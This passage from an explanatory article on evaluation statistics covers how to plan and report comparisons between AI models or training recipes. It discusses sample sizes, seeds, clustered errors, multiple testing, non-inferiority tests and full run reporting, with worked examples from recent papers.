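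The guideline for crossover trials recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects, because a relative effect alone can lead readers to overestimate a benefit when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of medical trials reported both, and absolute effects were missing much more often than relative ones.

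Papers on AI models sometimes omit even the numbers needed to work out the missing figure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 92 papers that used a language model as a judge to compare systems. About 70% stated how many items they tested, and about 20% stated whether they repeated the evaluation.

*MedRECT* (2025), which tests how well models correct errors in clinical texts, gives more of this information. For one measure of a fine-tuned model, it reports the relative improvement, 16.8%, and the two scores, 0.482 and 0.563. Accuracy at finding the sentence with the error rose by 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 15.0. On the English version of that test, accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 90.9%, which implies about 45% fewer errors.

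## How to test and report a comparison

A team can report an interval for a gap only if it has kept the results needed to compute it, so good reporting requires planning before the first training run. Official guidance on planning AI evaluations began to appear in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a first draft, on which the US standards agency asked for comments that January. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results.

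*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It recommends calculating the number of questions in advance, collecting several answers to each, and reporting error bars. The guide is for outside evaluators, who test finished models, so it doesn't cover training seeds, and a team comparing training recipes needs further steps.

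### State the claim first

The team should first write down whether its claim is about two checkpoints or two recipes. It needs to repeat training, with several runs of each recipe, only if the claim is about recipes.

Next, the team should choose one primary benchmark and, based on the model's intended use, the smallest gap that would matter on it. For example, a hospital might decide that a gain of less than two points would not justify switching models. Results on other benchmarks can be useful but are secondary.

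Writing these choices down before collecting data is called preregistration. In the Network's version, evaluators also draft the report and have it approved before they start work on the model. This prevents a team from testing ten benchmarks and then presenting the one with the largest gain as the main test.

### How many questions

The number of questions depends on how often the two models disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs

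n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

Here d is again the difference on one question, which is +1, −1 or 0. Its variance is the disagreement rate minus δ². If the models disagree on 12% of questions and the true gap is two points, n is 7.85 × (0.12 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 2,350 questions.

| Disagreement | One-point gap | Two-point gap | Three-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of questions | 4,700 | 1,170 | 520 |
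| 12% of questions | 9,410 | 2,350 | 1,040 |
| 30% of questions | 23,540 | 5,880 | 2,610 |

With only 200 questions and 12% disagreement, the true gap would have to be about 6.7 points for the same chance of detection.

A small pilot or published question-level results can provide the disagreement rate. In *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026), the top two models disagreed on 12.3% of 2,329 programming tasks about mathematical objects. Closely related models tend to disagree less. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves and mostly found disagreement on 3% to 13% of questions.

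Miller gives an example in which detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. Under the example's assumptions, a variance of 1/12 for each model's scores and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the correct value is 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to about 730. The advice is still sensible because many real comparisons are noisier than the example.

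Questions that both models always get right, or always get wrong, use compute without helping to separate them. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the model and two compressed copies of it. Dropping questions this way is riskier for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may teach a model to answer questions that its base model always fails, and those questions would be removed.

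The questions for the final test must also be separate from those used to choose prompts and settings. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. A team that needs 2,350 final questions would then need a benchmark of roughly 8,000 to 12,000. The Network notes that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages, so a team with a large benchmark can set aside a much smaller share for tuning.

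### How many answers to each question

If each model answers every question K times, the variance of the gap becomes

( ω² + (s_A² + s_B²) / K ) / n

where ω² is the variance between questions of the models' true difference, and s_A² and s_B² are the average variances of each model's answers to a single question. In Miller's example, with ω² corrected to 1/12 and both answer variances at 1/6, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of 12.9 points with one answer per question. Two answers lower this to 10.0 points, four to 8.1 and ten to 6.8. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7.

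The first few answers therefore provide most of the benefit. In this example, the two parts of the variance are equal at four answers per question. A team can estimate both parts from a pilot with several answers per question and stop adding answers when the answer part is small compared with ω².

When new questions are available, using them reduces the variance more than collecting the same number of repeated answers to existing questions. For a fixed total of N answers, n = N/K, so the variance is (Kω² + s_A² + s_B²)/N, which is lowest when K = 1. Repeated answers are useful mainly when the team has run out of questions or when writing new ones costs much more than running the model.

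They help most when the models are closely related, because ω² is then small. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. However, that average describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint a developer might release.

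### Combining questions and training seeds

A recipe claim has to allow for the luck of training as well. If each recipe runs with m training seeds, then approximately

variance of the gap = 2σ²/m + Var(d)/n

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe. The first term is the square of the standard error in the seed calculation for the Greek model. The second comes from the paired comparison.

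In the earlier example, models A and B disagree on 12% of 200 questions. If σ is one point and each recipe has three seeds, the seed term contributes a standard error of √(2/3), or 0.82 points, and the question term contributes 2.45. The combined standard error is √(0.82² + 2.45²), or about 2.6 points. Doubling the seeds to six lowers it only to 2.5, while doubling the questions to 400 lowers it to 1.9.

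On a larger test of 2,350 questions, the question term falls to 0.7 points and the seed term becomes the larger one. The total is 1.1 points, so the test has only about a 45% chance of detecting a true two-point gap between the recipes, compared with 80% for the same gap between two checkpoints. Reaching 80% for the recipes would take about 4,700 questions and eight seeds per recipe.

The formula assumes that σ is known and equal for both recipes, that no run collapses, and that the questions are unrelated. It doesn't account for changes of prompt, judge or base model, or for a new seed that helps on some questions and hurts on others. It can also count some noise twice, because a σ measured from test scores and Var(d) both include randomness in the sampled answers. When results are averaged over seeds, a Var(d) taken from one pair of checkpoints is too high, because averaging lowers it.

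The team must estimate σ from the total scores of whole runs. A more precise method uses the variation within individual questions, but Wang explains that it works for evaluation seeds and not for training seeds. Sampling randomness affects each answer independently, while a training seed can change many answers at once, as when the Greek model began answering "unknown" to most of the true logic statements.

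A mixed model, which estimates several sources of variance together, can avoid some of these shortcuts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* applies one to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data. A team could add a term for training runs to such a model.

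### Tune both models equally

Even in a large, carefully analysed test, one recipe can score higher because its developers tuned it better. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared versions of LoRA, the adapter method that the Greek team used. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems, and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. That test has 1,319 questions, so the 11-point gap is almost six standard errors even without pairing. But across a wide range of learning rates, ordinary LoRA's best score was higher than most variants' best scores.

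In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary LoRA and nine variants the same broad search. On mathematics with a small Alibaba model, the best average scores of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of each other. Different methods needed different learning rates. PiSSA, one of the variants, did best at about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's rate, so comparing the two at any single rate would have favoured one of them.

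Across other tasks and models, the tuned methods came within one or two points of each other. Some of those gaps could be real, but they are much smaller than the gains earlier papers reported. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of those papers and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and adapter size.

Equal tuning means giving each recipe the same number of attempts over a range wide enough to contain its best setting, then using validation questions to choose the setting. The chosen settings can differ between recipes. Similarly, the International Network says that scoring should always be the same for both models, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

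### Analyse the pairs, and keep related questions together

After the final run, the team should calculate d for every question, then the average gap and its interval. The number of disagreements alone is not evidence of a difference. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of results switched between right and wrong. Running it on different hardware or software switched up to 2.8%.

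The standard error also has to allow for related questions. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may miss all the questions about it, so ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. For a gap, the steps are:

1. Subtract the average gap from each question's d.
2. Add up the results within each group of related questions.
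3. Square each group's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the number of questions.

If results within a group are unrelated, positive and negative values tend to cancel, and the answer is close to the ordinary standard error. Correlated results give large totals and a larger standard error. Suppose the 200 questions for A and B came from 40 passages with five questions each. In the extreme case where d was the same for all five questions on a passage, the standard error would rise from 2.4 to 5.5 points.

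Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for single scores of Anthropic models. The last column below shows how many unrelated questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
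| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Pairing may reduce this imprecision when comparing two models, because a difficult passage often lowers both models' scores. A team that uses the bootstrap should resample whole groups of questions that share a passage.

### Several benchmarks, several chances

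Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If two equally good models take ten unrelated tests, the chance that at least one gap is significant at the 5% level is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

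Choosing among statistical tests creates the same problem. Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways: pooling all the questions, looking for the single worst benchmark, and combining the separate p-values with Fisher's method. They report a loss if any of the three gives p below 0.05. They acknowledge that this could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations.

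Their best-known result depends on this choice. They report that the method can detect a loss as small as 0.3 points, which they found in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with compressed working memory. Three tests of this loss gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, so the loss would not count as significant. If they had named the pooled test as their only test in advance, its p-value of 0.025 would have counted as significant.

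A single primary comparison doesn't need correction for multiple testing. Secondary results need it if the team wants to draw firm conclusions from them. Otherwise, the team can present them as exploratory.

### Showing that nothing was lost

Developers often claim that a compressed or fine-tuned model has lost no accuracy, but the lack of a significant loss doesn't establish this. An equivalence test can, by checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies between limits chosen in advance on both sides of zero. Because a claim of "no loss" concerns only one direction, it needs a non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish mammography trial.

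These tests need many questions. If two models have the same true accuracy and disagree on 12% of questions, an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss requires (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / 0.01², or about 7,400 questions. The formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. Ruling out a one-point difference in both directions requires about 10,300 questions.

The compression study used more than 20,000 questions per model, enough for narrow intervals. The table gives four of its results, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. "8-bit cache" means the model stored its record of earlier tokens in eight bits per number instead of sixteen, and also used eight-bit precision for some related calculations.

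| Model | Loss in points | 95% interval | Loss detected by pooled test? | One-point loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit model | −0.04 | −0.41 to +0.33 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit model | 0.20 | −0.05 to +0.45 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | +0.02 to +0.56 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | +0.42 to +1.16 | Yes | No |

The third row shows that a statistically detectable loss can still be smaller than a margin someone cares about. The test found no significant loss for the second model (p = 0.06), but "lossless" would be too strong. The data support the claim that it lost less than half a point on average across these benchmarks, though it could have lost more on one of them.

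### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) plans the strongest claim around the best evidence, which few researchers do. The method adapts models with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from token to token. It trains only the starting value of that summary and leaves every weight unchanged.

Young names one main claim, that the method beats LoRA on programming problems when both are used with a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model. That comparison used ten seeds per method. The new method averaged 72.2% (standard deviation 1.7 points), and LoRA averaged 61.5% (standard deviation 5.1 points). The gap is about six standard errors, counting only variation between runs.

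On a second model, the two methods scored 71.8% and 71.4%, with three seeds each. Young calls this result "supportive" and the methods statistically indistinguishable, without claiming that either is better. That wording fits the data, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +5 points. The paper also reports that training on programming problems did not improve results on database queries.

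The main comparison is still less certain than its p-value suggests, because it used only 84 test problems. If the two methods' results differed on 20% of them, the question term would be 4.7 points and the full standard error about 5, so the gap would be only about two standard errors for new problems of the same kind. The search for LoRA's settings also covered only four combinations, which is narrow by the standard of Lee and colleagues.

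Dan is similarly cautious about a small gap, describing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as "essentially tied" on FindStatBench. Each task asks for a program, which the benchmark runs on many hidden examples, 5.52 million in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 56.0% of the examples right and gpt-oss-120b got 55.1%, a gap of 0.92 points.

All the examples in a task test the same program, so the benchmark has at most 2,329 independent results. If the examples were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 0.03 points and the lead would be overwhelming. Dan estimated the noise by running a third model three times on 500 tasks, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This check is indirect because the two leading models could have different amounts of noise.

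A paired comparison gives more direct support. Claude completely solved 144 tasks that gpt-oss-120b did not, and the reverse was true for 143. The gap in the share of tasks solved is 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +1.5. This interval would support saying that the models are within two points of each other on this measure, but not within one.

### Cost, small gains and thresholds

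Many teams can't afford to train a large model eight times. They can still make a claim about the specific checkpoints they compared and say that they did not test the training recipe. They can also use most of their seeds on the main comparison, as Young did.

An estimate of training noise that takes less compute may help with planning. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Signal and Noise* (2025), measured how much scores fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks with large fluctuations also tended to vary more between training seeds, and the correlation was strong whether the seed changed the starting values (R² = 0.82) or the data order (R² = 0.86). A team can use these fluctuations to identify benchmarks that are likely to be noisy, but can't use them to calculate σ for a particular fine-tuning recipe, or learn from one healthy run how often others collapse.

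A second objection is that progress often comes from many gains that are each too small to detect. Ten real gains of half a point could add up to five points. At 12% disagreement, detecting one half-point gain would take about 38,000 questions, but detecting the combined five points would take about 370. A team can therefore adopt changes provisionally and test the complete recipe against the original. The combined gain may be less than five points, because some changes may fix the same errors and others may do nothing.

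Significance tests can also miss real gains. If B is two points better than A, a 200-question test has only about a 13% chance of finding a significant gap. Publishing only significant results would exaggerate the gain, because the measured lead would have to be at least 4.8 points to be significant. Reporting every gap with its interval avoids both problems and lets later researchers combine several small studies.

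A threshold is also unsuitable for some decisions. If A and B cost the same and a buyer has no other information, B is the better choice even at p = 0.54, since it has roughly a 79% chance of being the better checkpoint. The buyer loses little if B turns out to be worse. A published claim that recipe B is better needs stronger evidence, because other teams may spend time and money on it.

### Report every run

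The report should list every training run, including failed ones, and state any rule for leaving runs out. In one of Young's control experiments, LoRA with a larger adapter improved on the base model by an average of 2.1 points over ten seeds, even though one run collapsed to 4.8% accuracy. Leaving out that run would have raised the average gain to about 7.2 points.

The International Network also recommends recording the settings the team tried and rejected, and keeping full logs of the answers. Question-level results let other researchers make paired comparisons with new models. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argues that the statistical tools already exist but are used unevenly.

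The table below shows how a team might report the comparison of A and B. The second column uses the original 200-question test. The third describes a hypothetical follow-up to test a recipe claim, using the numbers of questions and seeds calculated earlier.

| | Original test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claim concerns | Two checkpoints | Two recipes |
| Smallest gap that matters | Not set in advance | 2 points |
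| Questions (all unrelated) | 200 | 4,700 |
| Training runs per recipe | 1 | 8 |
| Failed or excluded runs | Not stated | None |
| Settings tried per recipe | Not stated | 12 |
| Score of A | 80.0% | 80.1% (standard deviation 1.0) |
| Score of B | 82.0% | 81.9% (standard deviation 1.0) |
| Gap | +2.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.4 (questions and answers only) | 0.7 (also includes training) |
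| 95% interval | −2.8 to +6.8 | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Relative change in errors | 10% fewer | 9% fewer |

The second team originally announced that its model was two points better. An accurate announcement of the first test would read: "Checkpoint B answered 164 of 200 questions correctly and checkpoint A answered 160. The gap was 2.0 points (95% interval −2.8 to +6.8), so we do not know which is better. We trained each model once and did not compare the recipes."

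For the follow-up, the team could write: "Recipe B scored 1.8 points higher than recipe A (95% interval 0.4 to 3.2) over eight training runs per recipe and 4,700 questions. We tuned both recipes equally and excluded no runs. The gain is probably real for this base model and this kind of question, but it may be smaller than the two points we had decided would be worthwhile."
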